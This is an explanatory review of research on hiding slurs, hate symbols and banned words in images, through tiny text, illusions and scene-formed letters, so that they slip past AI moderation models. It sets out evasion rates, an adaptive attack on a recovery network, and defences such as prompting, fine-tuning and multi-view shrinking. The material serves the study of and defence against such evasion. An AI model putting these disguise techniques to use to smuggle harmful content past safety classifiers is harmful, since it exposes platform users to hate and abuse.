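Tiny text is hard to read, but its size doesn't disguise its meaning once a model has read it. GPT-5 extracted the text from 18.2 percent of the tiny-text images and passed 98.0 percent of them as safe. By the same arithmetic as before, it both extracted and passed at least 98.0 + 18.2 − 100 = 16.2 percent, which means it passed at least 89 percent of the tiny messages it read. With artistic lettering, it passed every message it extracted. Gemini passed at least half of the tiny messages it read.

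Accidental matches may account for some of this. The models may also have classified the words differently from the annotators. The instructions covered hate speech, pornography, violence and malicious redirection, which presumably includes luring users to another site. A model might read an unfamiliar web address or slang term correctly but classify it as harmless, even if it was plainly printed. That would still be an interpretation failure, but the disguise would not have caused it.

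So the evasion rates probably overstate how well the disguises work, by an unknown amount. The finding about reading is more reliable, because disagreement about policy cannot explain why GPT-5 extracted the text from only 0.3 percent of the illusions.

### Asking the model to look harder

Li and colleagues tested two defences. One, chain-of-thought prompting, tells a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers and requires no training. They prompted Qwen3-VL 235B to look for odd textures or details, transcribe all text however small or blurred, and consider hidden meanings before giving a verdict. To measure false positives, they collected 1,700 harmless images from the web.

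Overall evasion fell from 90.4 to 83.2 percent, and the false positive rate rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. The benefit varied a lot between techniques:

| Technique | Change in evasion (points) | Change in extraction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | −15.0 | +1.0 |
| Artistic or distorted | −11.5 | +3.0 |
| Low contrast | −11.1 | +2.0 |
| Occluded text | −8.5 | +6.5 |
| Tiny text | −8.0 | +5.1 |
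| Handwriting | −7.0 | −2.0 |
| Dense text masking | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Semantic camouflage | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| AI illusions | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The improvement on the puzzles seems to come from better interpretation. The model already extracted about half of them, and being told to look for hidden meanings may have helped it work out what they meant. On low-contrast images, however, evasion fell by 11.1 points while extraction rose by only 2.0, so the model probably flagged most of the extra images because they looked suspicious, without reading them in full. Flagging images for looking suspicious could also explain the extra false positives.

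On the illusions, evasion stayed at 99.0 percent. The model transcribed none of the hidden text, even though the prompt explicitly asked about strange textures. Li and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning can't make up for a failure to perceive the text, and this result supports that conclusion well. *ArmorOCR* also objects that prompts like this one have to be adapted to each benchmark. A prompt that lists the tricks in a test set will tend to work better on that set than on tricks users invent later.

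### Fine-tuning and the suspicion that it taught style

The other defence was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller and older model. They combined the 1,700 attack images with the 1,700 harmless ones and split them at random into equal halves, keeping the same mix of techniques in each. They then trained the model on one half and tested it on the other.

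Evasion fell from 95.0 to 13.5 percent. The rate dropped to 2.4 percent on tiny text, 4.8 percent on semantic camouflage and 5.8 percent on handwriting, and even on the illusions it fell from 97.0 to 15.4 percent. But the text extraction rate rose only from 24.8 to 34.9 percent, and the false positive rate increased from 1.6 to 8.2 percent.

The gap between the first two changes made the researchers suspicious. After training, the model flagged 86.5 percent of the attack images but extracted the text from only 34.9 percent. Even if it flagged every image it had read, it must have flagged at least 86.5 − 34.9 = 51.6 percent of the images without recovering the text. The minimum is 75.6 percent for the illusions and 70.9 percent for low contrast. Li and colleagues infer that the model mostly learned the visual style of the attacks.

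Training reinforces any feature that separates unsafe images from safe ones. If the unsafe images are full of messy handwriting and the safe ones are ordinary web pictures, a model can tell them apart by treating messy handwriting as unsafe. That rule works just as well on the test half, which contains the same nine techniques from the same sources. Nothing in the paper indicates that the harmless images included a comparable number of handwritten notes, receipts or illusions.

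Two other explanations could account for part of the gap. The model may have read enough of a message to recognise it as harmful but got a character wrong, which the extraction rule would count as unread. The training setup also limited images to 262,144 pixels, equivalent to 512 by 512. If the same limit applied in the test, shrinking may have destroyed some small print before the model could read it. Neither explanation works well for the illusions, whose letters are large and whose extraction rate was still only 9.0 percent after training. The researchers' suspicion is probably right, but they did not test it directly.

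Two experiments would test whether the model had learned to read better. The first would put harmless messages, such as birthday greetings, into the same nine disguises and count how many the model flags. The second would leave one technique out of the training half entirely and check whether the model still catches it. If the model had learned to read better, it should let the birthday greetings pass and have less trouble with the unfamiliar technique than before.

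A model that detects disguises may still be useful, as the Cagliari group argued about image spam, because few people have an innocent reason to hide a web address in a picture of a forest. But people post handwritten notes and photographs of receipts every day, and the fine-tuned model became most severe on those two styles and on small print. A platform that used it would want to know how many of its flags fall on harmless images such as a child's letter or a restaurant bill. The 8.2 percent figure is for general web images and doesn't measure this.

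### What the false alarms would cost

Half of the images in the fine-tuning test were attacks, a far larger share than a real platform would see. Suppose instead that 1,000 of every million images are attacks, a rate chosen for simplicity, and that SmuggleBench's averages apply to those 1,000 images.

The fine-tuned model would catch 86.5 percent of the attacks, or 865. It would also flag 8.2 percent of the 999,000 harmless images, which is about 81,900.

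| Model | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | Harmless images flagged | Wrong flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B, standard prompt | 96 | 15,000 | 156 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, chain-of-thought prompt | 168 | 42,000 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before fine-tuning | 50 | 16,000 | 320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after fine-tuning | 865 | 81,900 | 95 |

About 99 of every 100 images that the fine-tuned model flagged would be harmless. No platform could delete posts on that basis. It could send the flagged images to reviewers, but at half a minute each, checking the 83,000 flagged in every million uploads would take nearly 700 hours.

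Fine-tuning still adds fewer false alarms per additional catch than chain-of-thought prompting does. Chain-of-thought prompting catches 72 more attacks than the standard prompt but raises 27,000 more false alarms, or about 375 for each additional catch. Fine-tuning raises about 81 for each additional catch, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. These figures also depend on how common attacks are assumed to be. If attacks made up one image in a hundred, as they might among accounts that users have already reported, the fine-tuned model would make about nine wrong flags for every correct one, and human review would start to look affordable.

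### Newer models, and training them to read

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer current, but newer models still read at least one kind of disguised text poorly. In October 2026 Peng and colleagues tested them on text that forms part of an image's coarse structure, which people can read by squinting. The images resemble SmuggleBench's illusions, but all 1,076 came from a working moderation pipeline, where people had hidden web domains, contact details and slogans, typically in profile photos. Six human participants scored 98.6 out of 100 on transcribing the text, while Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3.

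Li and colleagues blamed the illusions on vision encoders, which they thought favour fine local texture over large-scale structure, but they did not compare many encoders. Peng and colleagues add evidence by training simple classifiers on the encoder's output in another model, Qwen3.5-9B. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether an image contained hidden text, but were much worse at identifying the character. The encoder's output therefore contained information that text was present, but mostly not enough detail to read it, and the model still reported that there was no text.

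Peng and colleagues then trained the model to transcribe hidden text rather than give verdicts. They used two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher received the original image, a shrunken version in which the hidden text is easier to see, and the correct transcription. The student received only the original image. As the student wrote its transcription, training moved its probabilities for each next piece of text towards the teacher's. After training, the student worked without the teacher or the shrunken image.

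Its score rose from 26.5 to 88.6, and training the vision encoder alone produced most of this gain. It also improved on hidden-text benchmarks from other researchers, from 3.7 to 66.7 percent on one and from 1.8 to 44.6 percent on another. Memorising a style would not easily explain these improvements, because a model can learn that a strange-looking forest is unsafe without reading the text hidden in it, but has to recover the characters to transcribe a web address.

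This is much better evidence of improved reading than Li and colleagues obtained, though the training sets, models and scoring rules all differ. It doesn't yet show that the model moderates better, because Peng and colleagues did not measure verdicts. There is therefore no evasion rate or false positive rate to compare with SmuggleBench's, and a model that transcribes a message perfectly can still approve it.

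The training method also affected the model's performance on other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions raised the hidden-text score to 72.5 but lowered the score on a standard test of questions about documents from 95.9 to 64.7. Training with the teacher lowered that score only to 93.0. The difference would matter to a platform that uses one model for all its images, because most of the text its users post is not hidden.

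## Slurs and symbols hidden in AI-generated scenes

GPT-5 could read almost none of the AI illusions in SmuggleBench, which are generated scenes whose shapes form letters. The same kind of picture can hide a slur or a swastika. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that people have already spread neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols this way.

The reason models miss these messages suggests that shrinking or blurring the picture before the model receives it could be a defence. Several groups have tried this, with results ranging from little improvement to near-perfect detection.

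### Why stepping back helps

In a picture of a forest, leaves and bark change the brightness every few pixels, while a shadow on a hillside changes it over hundreds. A hidden message is in the coarser variation. The parts of the scene inside its letters are on average slightly darker or lighter than the rest, but the leaves and rocks still have ordinary fine texture.

When a viewer steps back, neighbouring leaves merge into one average tone, but the letters are large enough to stay visible. Squinting has a similar effect. For example, if the pixels inside a letter are 20 brightness levels darker on average, but the texture makes single pixels vary by about 50 levels, the variation hides the difference. Averaging each block of 25 by 25 pixels would shrink this variation by a factor of √625 = 25, to about 2 levels, if it were independent from pixel to pixel. A difference of 20 would then be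 obvious. Neighbouring pixels in real texture resemble each other, so the variation cancels less completely, but the letter still becomes much clearer.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to read characters hidden in images, and all ten squinted or moved back without being told to. With no time limit, they read 99 percent of the characters hidden in realistic scenes. The six models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read between 3 and 5 percent of them. When each image appeared for only one second, people's accuracy fell to 60 percent, so a human reviewer working quickly through a queue might miss such a message too.

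A model normally receives one version of an image and can't view it from farther away. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested how this limits six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 300 images that each contain two overlaid phrases, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading.

At 512 by 512 pixels, the models read the outlined phrase in 80 to 100 percent of images but the shaded phrase in at most 1 percent, even when instructed to ignore the outlines. People read 96 percent of the shaded phrases. The researchers then shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which made the outlines illegible to everyone, and the same models read 94 to 100 percent of the shaded phrases. Shrinking can't add information, so the large images must already have contained the shaded letters, and the fine outlines kept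 the models from reading them.

Tu and colleagues found a possible mechanism in CLIP, a widely used vision encoder. They measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to the output. With plain characters, nearly all of the strongest attention fell on the character. For hidden characters, the share was about 60 percent, rising to 74 percent as the researchers filtered out fine detail. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized the hidden characters better as that share rose.

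### The Hateful Illusion dataset

Qu and colleagues combined each of 62 hateful messages with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 pictures. The messages were 23 slurs and slogans and 39 images of 18 hate symbols. Three members of the team judged every picture in two rounds.

In the first round, the annotators looked at each original picture and labelled it "high visibility" if they immediately saw one of the messages. In the second round, they looked at blurred and shrunken versions of the remaining pictures and labelled a picture "low visibility" if the message now appeared. A majority vote settled disagreements. This produced 1,571 labelled pictures, of which 1,031 were high-visibility and 540 low-visibility. The researchers discarded the other 289 because the message was incomplete or unrecognisable.

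Annotators labeled the hidden message as having low visibility in about 59 percent of the pictures with slurs, compared with 19 percent of those with symbols. Ordinary users would probably notice less than these labels suggest, because the annotators knew the list of possible messages.

### What the accuracy figures count

Qu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of hateful pictures a system flags, so an accuracy of 24.5 percent means an evasion rate of 75.5 percent. They included no harmless pictures in this test, so it gives no false positive rate. They also showed each system the 62 messages undisguised, a control that SmuggleBench lacks.

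This table gives the percentage flagged by each of the six moderation classifiers and by three of the nine vision-language models. Each vision-language model's figure is an average over three versions of a yes-or-no question.

| System | Plain slurs | Hidden slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 1.8 |
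| Microsoft, image only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft, multimodal | 21.7 | 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.2 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 20.9 | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 2.3 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 3.0 | 89.7 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 0.5 | 43.6 | 0.7 |

Q16, an open-source classifier, flagged 20.9 percent of the hidden slurs and 24.5 percent of the hidden symbols. No other classifier reached 4 percent, so the headline result for classifiers, "at most 20.9 to 24.5 percent", describes Q16 alone. Q16 is designed to flag inappropriate images in general, and it may have flagged some pictures because of the scene, such as a ruined building, without detecting the message.

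In the control, OpenAI's classifier missed 96 percent of the slurs in plain print and Google's missed all of them, so hiding the slurs could do little to lower their scores. The low scores of these commercial classifiers on hidden slurs are therefore weak evidence that they couldn't read the text, and they might well pass a hidden slur even if they could.

The disguise clearly caused the better vision-language models to miss messages they would otherwise have flagged. Gemini 2 flagged 87 percent of the plain slurs and 3 percent of the hidden ones. GPT-4o's perfect score on plain messages is less meaningful, because Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to choose them and dropped any that it did not consider hateful.

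Changing the prompt did not help much. One prompt told the model that the picture was visually deceptive and asked it to look for disguised letters or symbols. A chain-of-thought prompt told it to work through blurring and shrinking the picture before answering. With that prompt, LLaVA-Next flagged 10.2 percent of the hidden slurs and 9.0 percent of the hidden symbols, the best result for any vision-language model. Most of the others did worse than before, and GPT-4o fell to 0.4 percent on both.

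Even the 10.2 percent may not show that LLaVA-Next read the slurs. It flagged only 8.7 percent of them in plain print, and when the researchers asked it to name the hidden message, it named 1.5 percent of the slurs. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but the model may just have answered "yes" more often after a long warning about illusions.

### A digit breaks no rule

The naming test is the best evidence that these are reading failures. No vision-language model named more than 5.6 percent of the slurs or 6.5 percent of the symbols. Qu and colleagues then repeated the test on 260 pictures that each hid a single digit, and the best model, Gemini 2, named 9.5 percent. Naming a digit requires no knowledge of extremist slang, and there is no reason for a model to refuse, so the models must have failed to make out the shapes.

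They traced the failure to CLIP, which several of the open models use. CLIP's outputs for the hateful pictures clustered by scene, regardless of the hidden message, and matched a description of the scene better than the text of the message. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, which usually describe the obvious content of a picture. This may be why its outputs contain so little information about the hidden message. The companies behind the commercial models don't disclose enough about their encoders to show whether those models fail for the same reason.

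Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the gap between models and people remains. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 12 kinds of picture that require the viewer to assemble a whole from scattered or disguised parts, including words, phrases and animals hidden in generated scenes. The models averaged 18.7 percent and the best reached 29.7 percent, while seven people averaged 66.4 percent. On ordinary photographs of animals, the models averaged 78.4 percent.

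### Blurring, and retraining the encoder

Qu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to alter the picture before giving it to an existing model. The best results came from blurring it and then applying histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values to strengthen faint differences. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3 to 70 percent and Q16's from 21 to 82 percent. These rates again cover only hateful pictures.

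The second remedy was to train a classifier on top of CLIP, using the hateful pictures and about 1,500 harmless illusions that hid digits, objects or ordinary words. Including harmless illusions avoids a weakness of the SmuggleBench fine-tuning test, because a model that flagged every illusion would get half of the answers wrong. With CLIP left unchanged, the classifiers were 62 to 64 percent accurate, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best version, which also retrained CLIP, reached 93.8 percent, and its other scores imply a false positive rate of about 7 percent.

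The large gain from retraining the encoder fits what Peng and colleagues found when they trained a model to transcribe hidden text. But Qu and colleagues do not report keeping the test messages out of the training set. Each message appears in up to 30 scenes, so the classifier could have been tested on symbols whose shapes it had already learned in training. They also warn that the dataset is small enough for a model to overfit and learn quirks of the examples that don't hold elsewhere.

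### Shrinking the picture

Shrinking the picture is the simplest way to change the view. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested this in *SemVink* on HC-Bench, their set of 112 generated pictures, half with hidden words in Latin and other scripts and half with hidden objects such as faces and animals. When asked what the pictures contained, 11 models scored between 0 and 5.4 percent. Naming the hidden word or object and asking whether it was in the picture raised the best score only to 10.7 percent.

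The researchers then shrank each picture to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked the models again. Every model now scored between 91 and 100 percent. They also tried to imitate a squint by changing the brightness and contrast at full size, but almost every setting failed in a small trial on one picture. This makes sense if fine texture is the obstacle, because changing the contrast doesn't remove it.

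Other groups have reported much lower accuracy than the 91 to 100 percent. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) shrank the same 112 pictures for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, and accuracy fell from 17.0 to 2.7 percent. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 84 of the pictures. Shrinking them raised accuracy from 3.6 percent to at most about 30 percent on objects and 57 percent on words.

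Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Cai and Wang reported at least 91 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model of about the same size as the one Liu and colleagues used. Scoring probably matters, because people judged the answers in *SemVink* and accepted a general category, such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used automatic matching that often required a specific name. In *SemVink*, models that failed a question were also given a hint that contained the answer, and the paper does not make clear whether the high scores include answers given after hints. All 112 pictures have hidden content, so none of these tests could detect a model that reports hidden words where there are none.

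No single image size suits every hidden message, because too little shrinking leaves the texture in place and too much destroys the message. In an experiment by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B read 76 percent of large hidden characters but only 47 percent of small ones in the most strongly filtered and shrunken view. In the mildest view, it read 15 percent of large characters and 88 percent of small ones.

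Their method, SMSP, therefore gives the model the original image and three altered views together. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on their hidden characters from 13 to 84 percent, and its recognition of hidden messages in the Hateful Illusion dataset from 4.3 to 71 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70 percent, but GPT-5.2 reached only 27 percent. Including the original matters for ordinary posts, because without it the model's score on one of three standard tests of questions about images fell from 47.5 to 5 percent. With it, scores on all three tests changed by at most 3 points.

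### Seven views and a library of known messages

Chen and Soydaner's method, Adaptive View Retrieval, chooses how much to rely on each view and compares the picture with a library of known slurs and symbols. It works in these steps:

1. Software makes seven versions of the picture: the original, one with stronger contrast, one that joins up edges into outlines, three that separate a foreground shape from its background, and one that keeps only the coarse structure.
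2. It makes the same seven versions of every template in the library, where each template is a plain image of one message.
3. CLIP turns each version into a list of numbers, and a small trained network for each type of view adjusts that list.
4. Another small network, the gate, looks at CLIP's output for all seven versions of the picture and gives each view a weight. The weights add up to 1.
5. The software scores every template and retrieves the one with the highest score.
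6. A separate network takes the weighted combination of the picture's views and decides whether the picture is harmful.

The score of template j for a picture is

Sⱼ = τ × (α₁s₁ⱼ + α₂s₂ⱼ + … + α₇s₇ⱼ)

Here α₁ to α₇ are the weights, and s₁ⱼ is the similarity between the first view of the picture and the first view of template j, where 1 is a perfect match. The factor τ is the same for every template, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

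In a simplified case with two views and τ = 1, a picture hides symbol A. The original view has a similarity of 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B, because the surface scene resembles B. The coarse view has a similarity of 0.7 to A and 0.2 to B. If the gate gives the original view a weight of 0.2 and the coarse view a weight of 0.8, A scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 and B scores 0.22, so the software retrieves A. If the weights were reversed, A would score 0.22 and B 0.28, so the software would wrongly retrieve B.

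In the trained system, the gate relied mainly on the coarse view for slurs. For clearly visible symbols, it drew more evenly on the coarse view and the foreground shapes, but it shifted towards the coarse view when a symbol was faint.

Chen and Soydaner tested the method on the Hateful Illusion pictures, using pictures with hidden digits as the harmless cases. They split the data by message and averaged three training runs. Balanced accuracy was 93.2 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for a version trained on the original view alone and at most about 60 percent for fixed filters without training.

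The comparison with 79.5 percent is more informative because both systems were trained and only the views differed. It suggests that the additional views add about 14 points. The gate adds less, since balanced accuracy was still 89.1 percent when every view had the same weight. That 4-point difference is not much larger than the full system's standard deviation of 3.1 points across the three runs.

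The low score of the fixed filters is also a reason for caution about the detection rates that Qu and colleagues obtained by blurring. Chen and Soydaner found that some filters exposed more hidden hate but also caused false alarms, and a test on hateful pictures alone would not reveal those false alarms.

### What the harmless digits leave out

The 93.2 percent is the average of 95.9 percent on hateful pictures and 90.6 percent on digits. Chen and Soydaner count 58 errors among 1,170 test images, with 41 missed messages and 17 wrongly flagged digits. These figures fit a test set of 990 hateful pictures and 180 digits, probably totaled across the three runs, so the 9.4 percent false positive rate is based on few images.

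Digits are also a narrow sample of what people hide in pictures. The test contains no harmless words, so a system could catch every slur by flagging any hidden word. The harmless set that Qu and colleagues used for their CLIP classifier was more demanding in this respect because it included ordinary words and objects. Neither test included the ordinary photographs that make up most of a platform's uploads.

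The library limits the method to messages that somebody has already listed. Chen and Soydaner present the library as an advantage for platforms, because an operator can add a template without retraining the system. Adding a template lets retrieval name the new symbol, but it does not change whether the system classifies a picture as harmful, because the network that makes that classification never receives the retrieved template. An operator could instead flag any picture that matches a template marked as hateful, but the paper reports no balanced accuracy for that rule.

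Splitting the data by message does not fully test performance on new symbols either. The 39 symbol images show only 18 kinds of symbol, so a test picture may hide a variant of a symbol from the training set. Chen and Soydaner write that performance drops when they hold out whole families of symbols, but they give no figure. The library also could not contain a word if objects in the scene spell only part of it and a caption supplies the rest.

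They also report 98.2 percent on HC-Bench, where they gave the seven views to Qwen2-VL-2B one at a time, without the library or the gate. A picture counts as correct if any of the seven answers is right, but a moderation system has no way to determine which answer is correct when they differ.

### A re-test on 6,000 new pictures

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on their own dataset, which hides 50 shapes and 50 words at three levels of faintness. Half the words are nonsense, which makes them harder to guess. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B throughout. They chose their own settings for the seven views, took the most common answer, and left out the library and the gate, so their result does not test the full Adaptive View Retrieval system.

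| Method | Shapes named (%) | Words read (%) | False reports on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 6.3 | 2.6 | not reported |
| Shrinking, as in *SemVink* | 19.4 | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| Four views together, as in *SMSP* | 33.3 | 63.4 | 9.0 |
| Seven views, most common answer | 19.4 | 23.0 | 1.5 |
| ControlTrace | 60.2 | 61.6 | 5.3 |

That method's score on shapes would have risen from 19.4 to 45.1 percent if a correct answer on any of the seven views had counted, so the scoring rule behind the 98.2 percent can make a large difference.

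The paper's own method, ControlTrace, replaces the fixed filters with a small trained network. The network learned to redraw a shape without the scene by training on finished pictures paired with the plain shapes hidden in them. The vision-language model then receives only the redrawing. This greatly improved results on shapes but not on words, and it increased processing time by only 7 milliseconds per picture, about 5 percent.

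The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the model was still told that something was hidden but was allowed to answer "none". A false report there means the model named some object in an ordinary photograph. That object may have been harmless, so the rates do not directly measure how often posts would be wrongly flagged.

The models also found less when they could answer "none". On the faintest shapes, the four-view method's score fell from 12.7 to 3.9 percent and ControlTrace's from 45.4 to 36.3 percent. The prompts used with *SMSP* likewise told the model that something was hidden, so its 71 percent on hateful pictures may be too optimistic for a platform, where almost no picture contains anything hidden.

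Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, making small changes to the pictures designed to mislead their recovery network. Accuracy on the faintest shapes fell from 43 to 9 percent at the strongest level tested. They did not check whether people could still read the altered pictures. Even without an attack, accuracy on shapes fell to 4.8 percent on pictures from one generator setup not used to train the network. Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that adaptive evasion is possible but report no test of it, so their 93.2 percent applies to pictures whose makers were not trying to defeat Adaptive View Retrieval.

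## CamHarmTI: harmful words built from parts of a scene

A library of known slurs and symbols can't cover every harmful message, because the text around an ordinary word can make it harmful. CamHarmTI is a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts in which this happens. Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026 as *When Harmful Content Goes Invisible*. They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who built SmuggleBench.

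On the imaginary platform that bans picnics, such a post might pair a caption about the fine weather with a photograph of a meadow. The words "Join us for a" run along the top of the photograph, and the people and blankets in the middle form the word PICNIC. Neither the caption nor the unfinished sentence breaks a rule. A moderation system has to read the hidden word and connect it with the rest of the post to catch the violation, so it could fail at either step. The real posts break rules against hate speech, threats of violence, harassment, support for terrorism and encouragement of self-harm.

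### Three disguises and a control

The benchmark has more than 1,500 posts of each of three kinds:

- **Compositional:** ordinary parts of a scene, such as people, hair and mats on a beach, together suggest the letters.
- **Object-formed:** shells, leaves or fruit lie in the shape of the word, much as a shop might spell out a name with its products.
- **Brightness-modulated:** the letters are areas of the picture that are slightly darker than their surroundings.

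Li, Zhou and colleagues chose pictures partly for how well the word evaded OCR, then checked by hand that people could read it. The results therefore describe pictures in which the disguise worked. Without this selection, many such pictures would probably contain words that OCR detects or that nobody can read.

Before testing a model, the researchers gave it each sentence as typed text, once with the missing word filled in and once without it. They kept a post only if the model flagged the complete sentence and passed the incomplete one. This should remove most disagreements about policy, which made SmuggleBench's evasion rates hard to interpret, but it also means each model had its own set of posts. They also added a control with the same words in black on a white background.

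### Results for 12 models

Each cell in this table gives two percentages. The first is the text extraction rate, which here means the share of posts whose missing word the model recognised. The second is the share of posts the model flagged as harmful. The evasion rate is 100 minus the second number.

| Model | Plain text | Object-formed | Brightness | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 100.0 / 73.2 | 90.6 / 68.5 | 6.8 / 10.2 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
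| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 / 68.0 | 84.4 / 68.3 | 3.8 / 13.1 | 0.3 / 7.9 |
| Grok 4 | 97.7 / 92.7 | 88.7 / 80.9 | 8.8 / 15.6 | 1.0 / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.7 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.5 | 5.8 / 7.2 | 0.3 / 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100.0 / 97.5 | 73.7 / 78.0 | 4.2 / 15.8 | 0.6 / 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 / 94.6 | 70.4 / 76.6 | 4.9 / 35.2 | 0.5 / 30.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.4 / 96.1 | 87.0 / 84.6 | 5.4 / 23.8 | 0.3 / 22.6 |
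| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 77.2 / 68.4 | 69.8 / 57.9 | 7.7 / 43.5 | 0.4 / 38.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.3 / 62.4 | 54.1 / 51.0 | 4.6 / 34.0 | 2.1 / 27.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 79.0 / 49.5 | 60.2 / 47.2 | 6.1 / 24.6 | 0.0 / 19.4 |
| Bagel | 98.6 / 81.7 | 55.9 / 66.2 | 3.0 / 35.1 | 0.3 / 31.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 49.3 / 38.6 | 28.8 / 34.4 | 2.4 / 20.8 | 0.6 / 22.8 |

(Janus-Pro's extraction rates differ between the paper and its supplement, so its row is less reliable.)

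Grok 4 flagged 92.7 percent of the control posts, which were in plain print, but only 6.3 percent of the compositional ones. Words made of shells or leaves were much easier to read, presumably because their letters have ordinary edges.

No model read more than 2.1 percent of the compositional words. The abstract gives 2.10 percent as ChatGPT-4o's accuracy, but it probably names the wrong model, because the table lists that figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.3 percent for ChatGPT-4o. Judging by the exact percentages, LLaVA-1.5-7B read only four words in 194 posts, and ChatGPT-4o read only one in 384.

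A larger language model didn't help with reading. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but most of the extra ones are in the language model, and the vision encoders are similar. Both models read about half a percent of the compositional words. The larger model flagged only 11.3 percent of these posts, compared with 30.8 percent for the smaller one.

The models also did better on hate speech and violence than on harassment, terrorism and self-harm. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a pleasant scene may make a model less sensitive to signs of harm, but they did not test the same words with an unpleasant scene.

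More recent models have the same difficulty with harmless words. Pu and colleagues hid 20 English words, such as "faith", in generated scenes and told the models that parts of the scene formed letters. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, reading 8.4 percent correctly. GPT-5.5 read 2.0 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the much older GPT-4o. Seven people averaged 82.9 percent on a sample of the pictures. Refusals can't explain these results because the words are harmless, like the single digits that Qu and colleagues hid.

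### Reading against flagging

SmuggleBench reports how many images a model read and how many it passed, but these totals only set limits on how many it both read and passed. For CamHarmTI, Li, Zhou and colleagues checked both results for each post and counted the combinations. The paper gives the counts for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the supplement to the conference version, *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2026), adds the other models. All figures here are percentages of posts.

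| Model and kind of post | Neither read nor flagged | Read, not flagged | Flagged, not read | Read and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-72B** | | | | |
| Plain text | 0.00 | 2.54 | 0.00 | 97.46 |
| Object-formed | 20.90 | 1.13 | 5.37 | 72.60 |
| Brightness | 84.18 | 0.00 (corrected) | 11.58 | 4.24 |
| Compositional | 88.70 | 0.00 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| **ChatGPT-4o** | | | | |
| Plain text | 0.00 | 26.82 | 0.00 | 73.18 |
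| Object-formed | 9.38 | 22.14 | 0.00 | 68.49 |
| Brightness | 89.32 | 0.52 (corrected) | 3.91 | 6.25 |
| Compositional | 99.48 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The table above corrects two cells from the paper. The paper prints 4.24 where the table has 0.00, which makes the row add up to 104.24 percent. The totals of the supplement's brightness rows are also too large, each by the amount in its last cell. The researchers evidently entered the share of all posts the model read instead of the share it read and did not flag. Subtracting the last cell from that figure corrects each row and agrees with the overall rates in the paper.

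Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed 22.03 percent of the object-formed posts, and about 95 percent of those misses were reading failures. With compositional words, all of the misses were reading failures. The model flagged nearly everything it read, so better reading would prevent most of its misses.

ChatGPT-4o, by contrast, missed 31.5 percent of the object-formed posts, and it had read the word in 70 percent of those. This report counts the misses where it read the word as interpretation failures, but the disguise did not cause them, because ChatGPT-4o also read and let through 26.8 percent of the plain-print control posts.

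Oddly, ChatGPT-4o passed many of the plain posts, even though it had flagged the same sentences as typed text before the test. The test used somewhat different instructions, which required the models to treat unfinished phrases as neutral and never fill in a missing word. This may have made ChatGPT-4o more lenient about complete sentences too. It may also judge words in a picture differently from typed ones.

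The posts that a model flagged without reading are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-72B flagged 10.73 percent of the compositional posts this way, and LLaVA-1.5-13B flagged 38.9 percent of them after reading almost none. The models may have guessed the missing word from the unfinished sentence, despite the instructions, or reacted to something suspicious in the picture. The benchmark counts these flags as successes, but they are not evidence that the models understood the posts.

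### Informed and uninformed viewers

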